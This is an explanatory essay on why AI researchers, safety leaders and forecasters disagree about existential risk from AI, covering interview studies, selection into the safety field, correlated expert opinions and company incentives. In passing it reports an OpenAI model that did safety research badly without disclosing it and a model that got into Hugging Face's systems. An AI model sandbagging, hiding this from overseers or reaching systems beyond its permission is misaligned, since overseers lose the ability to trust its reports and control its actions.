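Several interviewees thought that current AI lacked something essential. One argued that the success of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was no evidence that superintelligence was near, because nobody knew what was missing. Others thought that shortages of chips and electricity would hold an AI back, or that people would notice its plans and switch it off. One expected AI to absorb some human morality from its training data. Some thought alignment would be easy, while at least one thought it was impossible. Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up.

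Some wanted the kind of evidence a charity evaluator would ask for. One person said they had never seen a peer-reviewed paper describing even a preliminary AGI, "but I do see people starving". Others suspected that status or deference to a few thinkers had inflated the worry.

The skeptics Trötzmüller interviewed had joined a movement devoted to doing the most good, and most of their objections were about what AI can do and how anyone could know. That suggests values aren't the main reason for their doubts. But Trötzmüller left out general arguments about longtermism, so his list would understate any disagreement about how much future people matter.

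### Disagreement on the Lex Fridman podcast

Lex Fridman's podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and company leaders. Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses language models to analyse what guests said about AI's risks and effects. A September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from different speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The models looked for the root disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

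If guests disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, considered permanent control of superintelligence impossible and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep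 up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, without the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists expect abilities and goals that nobody planned to emerge. The contrast resembles the one between the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views in Field's survey.

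The low figure for values supports the view that values don't explain why people disagree about the probability of the danger, but it leaves open how far they explain disagreement about its priority. Hardly anyone would defend human extinction on a podcast, so agreement that it would be bad was predictable. The comparison also mostly concerned how real the danger is, rather than where it should rank among other problems.

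The reasons people give for a belief may not be what caused it, which is a more general problem with all of this evidence. Koçak and colleagues explicitly make no claims about why the guests argued as they did. Someone who finds talk of superintelligence absurd can usually think of an objection when an interviewer asks for one, and someone who picked up the worry from friends can repeat the standard argument for it. Many of Gates's interviewees were hearing the claims for the first time and had to find reasons on the spot. One rough check is whether people change their minds when events undermine the reason they gave.

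### How far to trust an argument without an experiment

Many researchers distrust long chains of theory. In *More is different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, contrasts two ways of thinking about safety. The "Engineering approach" starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or are likely to grow. The "Philosophy approach" starts by imagining extremely advanced systems and asks what might go wrong with them.

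Steinhardt thinks machine learning needs more philosophy because systems can change in kind as they get bigger, so today's faults may be a poor guide to later ones. A reader objected that all his evidence for such changes came from engineering, and that he had given no sign that philosophers predicted them any better. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths. He estimated that the field's usual mix is about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and said he would prefer something like half and half.

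The reader had a point about the evidence, but theorists described machines that hide things from their overseers long before anyone had built one, and OpenAI has since reported a model that did worse safety research without disclosing it. But it is easier to predict that a kind of behaviour will appear than to predict how bad it will get, and the case for catastrophe depends on predicting how bad it will get.

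Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a cautious forecaster of a bridge's toll revenue assumes that half the expected number of drivers will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Bensinger thinks AI researchers reason like the forecaster when they should reason like the engineer. He also accuses the field of waiting for an unmistakable alarm that will never come, assuming that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and thinking about extinction as if it were a story.

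One reader replied that Bensinger had misread the researchers' survey answers. In this reader's view, most of them give a 5% or 10% chance of extinction because the survey asks for a number, not because they really believe it. In practice, they ignore any possibility without direct evidence. This would explain why so many researchers give alarming probabilities and then carry on with other work. If the reader is right, good experiments might persuade these researchers, but better arguments about expected deaths will have little effect.

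The bridge example is also weak because engineers know roughly what trucks weigh, while nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. But Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, and says that AI wouldn't deserve major attention if the danger were very improbable.

The best-known alternative to his view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. They intend this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. O'Donovan's team also used the phrase "normal technology" to describe how most AI researchers seem to see AI.

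Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides on their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe how a new method first has to become a useful product, then individuals start using it, and only later does everyone else adapt. He sees a big gap between models and products, and a model's test scores don't show whether anyone will find the product useful. In their newsletter, the two also deny that AI will have sudden effects when it reaches some threshold of ability. The essay calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends that governments concentrate on making society resilient.

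A reply from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. A more serious objection is that slow adoption delays only the effects that depend on it. A company can use its newest model for its own research before any customer has it, and the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 could do so without being widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a resilient society would protect such systems better and recover when protection fails. If so, they and their critics, like LeCun and Yampolskiy, disagree mainly about whether society could recover from the worst failures.

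### "AGI is too far off"

In 2022, expecting AGI to be far off was a respectable reason for not worrying. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought it would take more than 50 years, partly because earlier predictions had failed so often. The same interviewee would have supported "a lot of effort" if convinced that AGI was 20 years away.

Events in mathematics have since made it much harder to assume long delays. On 19 July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had failed in an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, but had made progress on a related problem. The headline of Scientific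 American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* was correct when it was published but stopped being correct about three months later.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step; independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were far from certain that AI would help solve any of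 them by 2040.

Mathematics suits AI well because a computer can check proofs automatically, which gives a model reliable feedback as it practises. Nothing similar exists for running a company or winning a war, so the proofs don't show that AGI has arrived or is about to. They do refute the idea, common in the 2022 interviews, that systems built on statistical patterns could never do original intellectual work. Even the superforecasters' median date for AGI, if AGI comes this century, now falls within the working lives of many of the doctoral students Gates interviewed.

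It is less clear that researchers were calm because they thought advanced AI was far off. When the researchers in Grace's surveys predicted earlier dates in 2023, they did not become more worried. Many must have had other reasons for not worrying, whatever they would have told an interviewer.

### "AI systems are tools without goals"

Gates's interviewees often said that designers wouldn't give an AI an objective that made it resist being switched off. At the time, the best-known language models answered a prompt and then stopped, so it was fair to call them tools. Companies now sell agents that work towards a user's goal for hours and choose the intermediate steps themselves. These agents have goals in the practical sense that matters here, whether or not they want anything.

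A weaker version of this argument can still be made, that an AI's goals come from people and will stay close to what those people intended. GPT-6 Astra did safety research badly without saying so, which counts against this because no user had asked for worse work. However, the model may well have learned its ethical doubts about the work from people, and doing research badly falls far short of seizing power.

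*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the theory behind the worry more directly. It argues that claims about the dangerous goals of advanced AI, including instrumental convergence, don't apply to real-world intelligence because of the "frame problem", the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had also cited the frame problem, and concluded that an AI could never think outside the framework its designers had built.

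The argument may well count against a machine that foresees every human move, which some accounts of AI takeover seem to require. It is less convincing against goal-seeking in general, because people face the frame problem too and some still gain a great deal of power.

### "Society will correct problems as they appear"

Many of the objections researchers raised in Gates's interviews rested on the assumption that companies, governments or society in general had safeguards or would develop them in time. This is easier to believe if the world changes slowly, as the sceptical forecasters assumed, because there would be time to react.

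Part of it is true, since companies and governments do test AI systems. OpenAI itself found and published the problem with GPT-6 Astra, though good monitoring would have caught it sooner. Speed also matters, because safeguards designed in August 2026 around what Claude could then do in mathematics would have been out of date by late November, and few institutions change their rules that quickly.

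This reason also depends on somebody being worried enough to make the corrections. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought AI safety was overrated because such amazing people were already working on it. That can be a sensible reason to choose another career, but it is a poor reason to think the danger was never real. If too many people relied on it, too few would be left working on AI safety.

Past experience supports optimism about failures people can learn from. Aviation became safer because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. AI developers can do the same after a bad product or a security breach, but not after a catastrophe that leaves humanity unable to act. LeCun expects people to be able to fix AI failures, while Yampolskiy thinks there will eventually be one they can't fix.

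## Selection and social networks

When people explain their views on AI, they usually don't mention where they first heard the arguments or who they were spending time with then. Many AI safety researchers first heard them through the same few websites and training programmes, and in the same few cities.

### How the AI safety community grew

Worry about superintelligence developed mostly outside universities. Many of today's prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, helped draw them to the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, but David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that most academics thought the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability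 researcher at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

Academics who felt that way stayed out, and the people who went in built their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student who they think resembles many real people. She worries about the ethics of her subject, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads forum posts about making them safer. By then, one community has influenced most of the big decisions in her life.

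Career advisers and training programmes help people along this path. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, listed 496 vacancies in AI and several other causes on its job board in July 2020, according to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Transformer reports that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The people who run such programmes therefore have a lot of say over who enters the field.

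Personal acquaintance matters too. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even a researcher with a job in AI alignment has to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong first.

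A small circle of donors pays for much of this. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014. By Transformer's count, more than $205 million has gone to work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the community funds at least some criticism of itself.

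For a few months in 2022, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was a second very large donor. It dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Some of its grants freed computer science professors from a semester's teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that professors treated this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it, which suggests that money can get people to work on a subject without changing what they believe.

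The same people also move between the organisations. The testing organisation METR has hired from the leading AI companies, from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded. Researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often share houses, and some of them date one another. A small field that worked almost alone for years was bound to become close-knit, and many couples work together in university departments too. Still, people need more courage to tell a housemate that their career is based on a mistake than to tell a stranger.

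### The study of the field's "epistemic culture"

Ahmed and colleagues studied the epistemic culture of AI safety, meaning its shared way of producing and judging knowledge. They started from the Future Fund and looked at four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the people they came across had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from physics and philosophy. Many had read the same books: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others soon built on it.

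Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, where recruitment and research reinforce each other. That would allow a belief to spread faster than the evidence for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn of an intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, because the community now relies heavily on trust and reputation.

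The study describes one community and has no comparison group. AI researchers in general also share courses, conferences and employers, and an ethnographer could probably find an epistemic culture there too. A study like this also can't separate people who became worried after joining from people who joined because they were worried. Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. They might pick up the worry later from their friends, or never share it.

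Critics of AI safety have their own circles too. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Several had struggled to publish their work elsewhere, sometimes because reviewers found it too negative. Safety researchers outside universities tend to give other reasons for not publishing in the usual places. According to Krueger, quoted in Transformer, they say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and are too busy.

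### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, safety with safety or ethics with ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been around half. But 51% of the authors had used keywords from both fields in their papers. The published percentages are consistent only if every author is counted in one camp, so the calculation must have either excluded these people or assigned them to a camp. Either way, the 83.1% figure doesn't show how many people work on both subjects.

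Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people link the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people has nothing to do with the divide. The share of safety–ethics pairs connected by chains of five steps or fewer is a better measure of separation, and it shows a real but modest divide. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

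AI ethics and AI safety researchers also study some of the same subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about the risks of future AI abilities, but both wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers came from two established conferences. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted only to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered most of the safety papers from the websites of research groups and individual researchers.

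The separation between safety researchers and the rest of machine learning matters more for the gap in worry, but neither study covers it. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. By this measure, safety research has joined the mainstream. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 97.1% of them appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning or language processing.

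But only 1.3% of the 2,182 safety papers, about 28 in six years, were about controlling AI systems that might resist, AI scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. A machine-learning researcher at the big conferences now sees plenty of work called safety but hardly any about AI takeover. The people who join a field also decide which harms count, and Silva's own complaint is that this field leaves racism out of its idea of catastrophe. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

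### How a gap can open without anyone learning anything

The safety community could end up far more worried than everyone else in AI just because worried people are more likely to join it. This could happen even if everyone formed an opinion about the danger early on and never changed it.

We can put numbers on this using Grace's survey, in which the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. We also assume that the estimates follow a normal curve in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 5% is 1 to 19 and 10% is 1 to 9. Taking logarithms spreads out the small probabilities, which would otherwise bunch up near zero.

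1. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 10% are −2.20.
2. For 38% of people to be above 10%, the curve needs a standard deviation of about 2.45.
3. If only those 38% join the safety field, the median member is someone with 19% of all researchers above them. On a normal curve that is 0.88 standard deviations above the middle.
4. That person's log-odds are −2.94 + 0.88 × 2.45, or about −0.8, which is a probability of 31%.

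| Who is counted | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 5% | 1% to 22% |
| Only those above 10% | 31% | 17% to 56% |
| Only those below 10% | 1.5% | 0.4% to 4% |
| Leaders at the February 2026 summit (actual answers) | 25% | 14% to 50% |

The simple filter gives a slightly higher median than the summit's and a similar spread. It puts 16% of the joiners at 70% or higher, compared with 15% at the summit. A sharp cut-off at 10% is artificial, and the lowest answer at the summit was 5%. Moving the cut-off to 5% gives a median of 22%. A gentler filter also works. If each tenfold increase in the odds a person gives only doubles their chance of joining, the joiners' median is about 24%, though their answers are more spread out than the summit's.

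The curve itself is more doubtful. It implies that researchers' average estimate is about 16%, but their actual average on this question was 9%, so the curve overstates the number of very worried people. The published medians, means and shares show, without relying on the curve, that researchers who gave at least 10% on this question must have averaged between 14% and 24%. On Grace's more direct question about extinction or disempowerment, where the overall average was 16.2%, the corresponding range is about 28% to 34%. The average at the summit was 34%. Selection alone could therefore produce anything from a fair part of the gap to nearly all of it, depending on which question is the better guide.

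The filter can also work in the opposite direction, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a good reason not to build it. If everyone who put the risk above 10% left AI research, the median among those who stayed would be 1.5%. If half of them left, it would be about 3%. The researchers' 5% could therefore come from a population that was more worried before some of its members left or chose other work, and surveys of people who work in AI don't include those who decided against it. With both filters at full strength, the two groups' medians would differ by a factor of twenty, even though both groups came from the same population.

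Worry also draws people into AI companies. Ahmed's imaginary student took her job because she was worried. Émile Torres, a critic who used to work on AI safety, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of the same movement as the safety field. Torres thinks the movement's members believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or ruin, which led some of them to start companies. Nobody knows whether worry has drawn more people into building AI than it has deterred.

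People who were already worried about AI when they joined may still be right, just as doctors who specialise in a disease because they think it is dangerous may be right. But specialists' high estimate of a danger is weaker evidence when they held it before they specialised. An oversubscribed fellowship such as MATS could test how much people change after they join by comparing, a few years later, the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If both groups were equally worried, selection would be the better explanation. If the accepted group had become more worried, they must have learned something or picked up the worry from their colleagues.

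### What 59 opinions are worth

Fifty-nine experts sound like a lot of evidence. Averaging their answers cancels out the mistakes they make separately, but does nothing about a mistake they all share. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* people is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *m* people with independent errors has an error variance of *v*/*m*. The average of *n* people whose errors have correlation *r* has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

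With a correlation of 0.5, 59 people are equivalent to 59/30, or about two, independent people. Inviting another thousand people like them would still leave the number at about two, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the 59 would be equivalent to nearly nine independent people.

Nobody has measured the real correlation, but there are reasons to think it is high in AI safety, where people have read the same books and forums and often know each other. The answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, but this is compatible with a high correlation, because a shared mistake pushes everyone's answer in the same direction and leaves the differences between them much as they were. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This probably helps a bit, but people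 can't easily set aside what they have absorbed from colleagues over the years.

AI researchers have the same problem. Grace's survey had 2,778 respondents, but if their errors also correlate at 0.5, their answers carry about as much information as those of two independent people, or about ten if the correlation is 0.1. Many of them took similar courses, publish at the same conferences and work for a handful of large companies. For decades, many also heard from teachers and colleagues that talk of superintelligence was science fiction. The researchers' consensus deserves more weight than the safety leaders' only if the researchers think more independently, which a large sample doesn't show.

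Asking a different kind of person helps more than asking more people of the same kind. If the safety leaders count as two independent opinions and the researchers count as two, together they count as four, provided the two groups make unrelated mistakes. Opinions can also be correlated because people have all seen the same strong evidence and are right. The formula discounts only the errors they share.

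### Which arguments people write down

Selection can affect the arguments as well as the people. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has argued that a small and clever community has spent years finding reasons to fear AI, while no community has put the same effort into finding reasons not to. Someone who hears the case and thinks the risk is less than one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years perfecting their objections, so the best arguments against the worry may never be published.

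The worried side would look stronger than it is, even to a fair-minded reader, if its advocates had studied the arguments more than their critics had. Sempere quotes a discussion among his fellow forecasters that compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Professional apologists know every common objection and have an answer ready, while most atheists have never studied those answers, so the apologist tends to win the conversation whether or not God exists. Similarly, an AI safety advocate can answer each newcomer's objection separately, and nobody ever weighs all the objections together.

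The forecasters conceded that defenders of evolution once built up a similar stock of replies to creationists, and evolution is true. A community's skill in debate is therefore weak evidence for or against its beliefs. Sempere also noticed that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He suspects social pressure, since people away from their usual surroundings are more open to many unusual beliefs, true or false. He was arguing against near-certainty of catastrophe, though, and put his own estimate at around 10% by 2070.

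Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar complaint from inside the field in 2020. He told Lempel and colleagues that he had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first encountered them, but that they had since received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many careers people were committing to them. Very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments and written down point by point where they disagreed.

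One of Garfinkel's objections was to the common argument that, because most possible goals for a superintelligent machine would be disastrous for humans, the machine we build will probably have a disastrous one. He pointed out that most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet nobody expects to fly with a window open, because designers don't choose at random. The useful question is whether the process that produces AI tends to favour safe goals, and counting the possible goals can't answer it. Garfinkel still supported the growth of AI safety as a field, partly because so few people were working on it.

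A defender of the worried view replied to Sempere that people had argued about AI risk in both directions for years, so few arguments were left unexplored, and anyone could now read the existing ones and judge for themselves. The defender added that social pressure was stronger against worrying than for it. The idea that machines might kill everyone sounds like a film plot, so people outside the community feel silly taking it seriously, and some need to be around others who take it seriously before they can think it through. This might explain why people who move to the Bay Area become more worried without anyone pressuring them.

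The reply about pressure is good, because ridicule can suppress a true idea as easily as friends can spread a false one. The claim that few arguments were left is easier to defend now that sceptics have written more. Sempere's imbalance still exists, but Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have published long critiques, and the typical sceptic in the 2023 debate spent 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk at about 0.1%.

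### Whether the summit was an echo chamber

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organisers of the February 2026 summit presented its survey. He said they invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, gave them memos by some of the cluster's most central people, polled them, and then reported the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He especially doubted the finding that people wanted more work on humans using AI to seize power, because several widely read memos had recommended it.

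One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards one set of views, but thought Kulveit had overstated the effect. The organisers had first highlighted some memos, then ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos ranked low. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading much. The organiser also pointed out that the attendees had disagreed widely.

Another commenter named five groups that such an event could easily under-represent: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions, and Anthropic's circle. An attendee thought that two or three of the five were decently represented. According to a further comment, people who expect AGI to be far away rarely become AI safety leaders, so the guests were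 chosen from a group that was already self-selected.

Kulveit's complaint applies much more to the attendees' priorities than to their median risk estimate of 25%. A few memos could easily change what people want to fund this year, but are less likely to change an estimate someone has held for a decade. A broader guest list would not necessarily have lowered the median either, because academic researchers would probably have brought it down, while pause campaigners and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unusually worried staff would have raised it.

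### Whom an outsider should trust

Most people will never study the arguments for 80 hours, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who moved into biosecurity research, has defended a demanding form of epistemic modesty within effective altruism. He thinks a person's considered belief should match what the relevant experts think on balance, with their own impression counting as one opinion among many. Being convinced by an argument is no reason to give one's own opinion extra weight, he argues, because well-informed people on the other side are just as convinced by theirs.

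Modesty, in the sense of deferring to experts, was a common argument against worrying about AI when nearly all the experts seemed unconcerned. Its implications are less clear now, because they depend on which experts one counts. Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to the median safety leader (25%), the median AI researcher (5%) and the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament (0.38%), ignoring the differences between the questions they answered. Averaging the three probabilities gives 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 4%. Both numbers are too large to dismiss but far from certainty. Counting only safety leaders would give 25%, and counting only superforecasters would give 0.38%.

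In most fields, outsiders can trust experts because their work has been tested by results, such as bridges that stay up and patients who recover. Nobody has had this kind of feedback on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet. AI researchers know how current systems work, but have a poor record of predicting what later ones will do. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they already believed them. Superforecasters have a proven record only on short-range questions.

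Deference also makes it harder to count independent opinions. In a comment on Sempere's post, an 80,000 Hours staff member explained how they had arrived at about 5%. They found the arguments of highly worried people persuasive, settled on a fairly high number, and then lowered it because of doubts like Sempere's. This is reasonable for one person, but if many people do it, their estimates are lowered versions of a few original ones and add little evidence of their own. The staff member also worried that people who expect their estimates to be lowered will exaggerate to compensate, though another commenter saw no sign of this. In the 2023 debate, the beliefs of people on each side also seemed to depend partly on whether their peers would change their minds.

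*Against EA community received wisdom* is by an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% but urges effective altruists to put little trust in one another's consensus on practical questions, such as how much experience matters or whether peer review helps to find the truth. On this view, the community could be right about the danger and still be bad at running organisations or checking research.

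Policymakers can't wait for the experts to agree. The speaker at a seminar described in ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* tried to work out when policymakers should defer to the researchers who warn of disaster, and on what. The speaker started from the claim that the stakes give policymakers decisive reason to assume these researchers are broadly right. That claim is too hasty, because high stakes can justify preparing for something that probably won't happen, but they don't make it more likely. A government that is only preparing for disaster may also choose different policies from one that is convinced by the warnings.

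An outsider can defer to different people on different parts of the question. Engineers at the leading companies probably know best what the newest systems can do, and independent testers can check their claims. Economists and historians know more about how quickly societies absorb new technology, and superforecasters are good at noticing when a prediction departs too far from what usually happens. None of these groups has a tested record of predicting whether a machine far more capable than humans would turn against them.

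## Money, careers and reputation

When nobody has a proven track record on a question, people ask who gains from each answer. In the dispute over AI, they accuse both sides, and the AI companies, of taking positions that benefit themselves. The three most common accusations often appear together, but they lead to different predictions, so evidence for one can count against another.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
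|---|---|---|
| AI researchers play down a danger that their own work would create | People who earn their living from AI express less worry than others, and speak more freely once they leave | Employees with a lot to lose warn about the danger in public |
| AI safety organisations live on worry | Worry follows the money available for it | People voiced the worry before anyone would pay for it, or gave up money to voice it |
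| AI companies exaggerate the danger, to advertise their products or to burden rivals with regulation | Companies talk about catastrophe while their staff are calm in private | Staff are more worried in private than their employers are in public |

Incentives can make people hide their beliefs or change them. To keep a job, a researcher might keep quiet about a fear or talk himself out of it. Anonymous surveys help with the first problem but not the second.

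### Researchers with something to lose

Surveys found no clear difference in how much people in industry and academia worry about extinction. That counts against the first claim, though not decisively, because academics also build their careers on AI. A closer test is to compare what people say while a company employs them with what they say after they leave.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied that he had left to criticise the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports his view that he couldn't speak that freely while Google was paying him. So the job did affect what he said, but it evidently didn't stop him from becoming worried. Money wasn't his only reason for continuing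 the work. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb: if you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Hinton was also 75 when he left, and had less to lose than someone in mid-career.

Some staff leaving OpenAI faced a more direct financial risk. The company had asked them to promise not to criticise it and had tied that promise to shares they had already earned, so speaking out could have cost them a lot of money, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) explains. The ban was for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed broke it, according to the Vox reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had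 never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. About a week after Vox's first report, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. TIME put the shares he risked at about $2 million, and he guessed they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He probably kept them, because OpenAI later told former staff that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. But he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Nobody knows how many others signed and kept quiet, or what they would have said.

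In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to stop punishing people who criticise them over risks. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. This fits the first claim, at least about what people will say in public.

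The case of Jacob Coxon in September 2026 fits it less well. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he still owned OpenAI shares but had nothing more to gain from Anthropic's valuation. The public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, matters more for the first claim than Coxon's departure does. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. He said this when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which suggests that money does not reliably keep people quiet.

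The departure of worried employees can also lower the average level of concern at a company, even if no one changes their mind. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on long-term risks had left within several months.

### The comparison with tobacco

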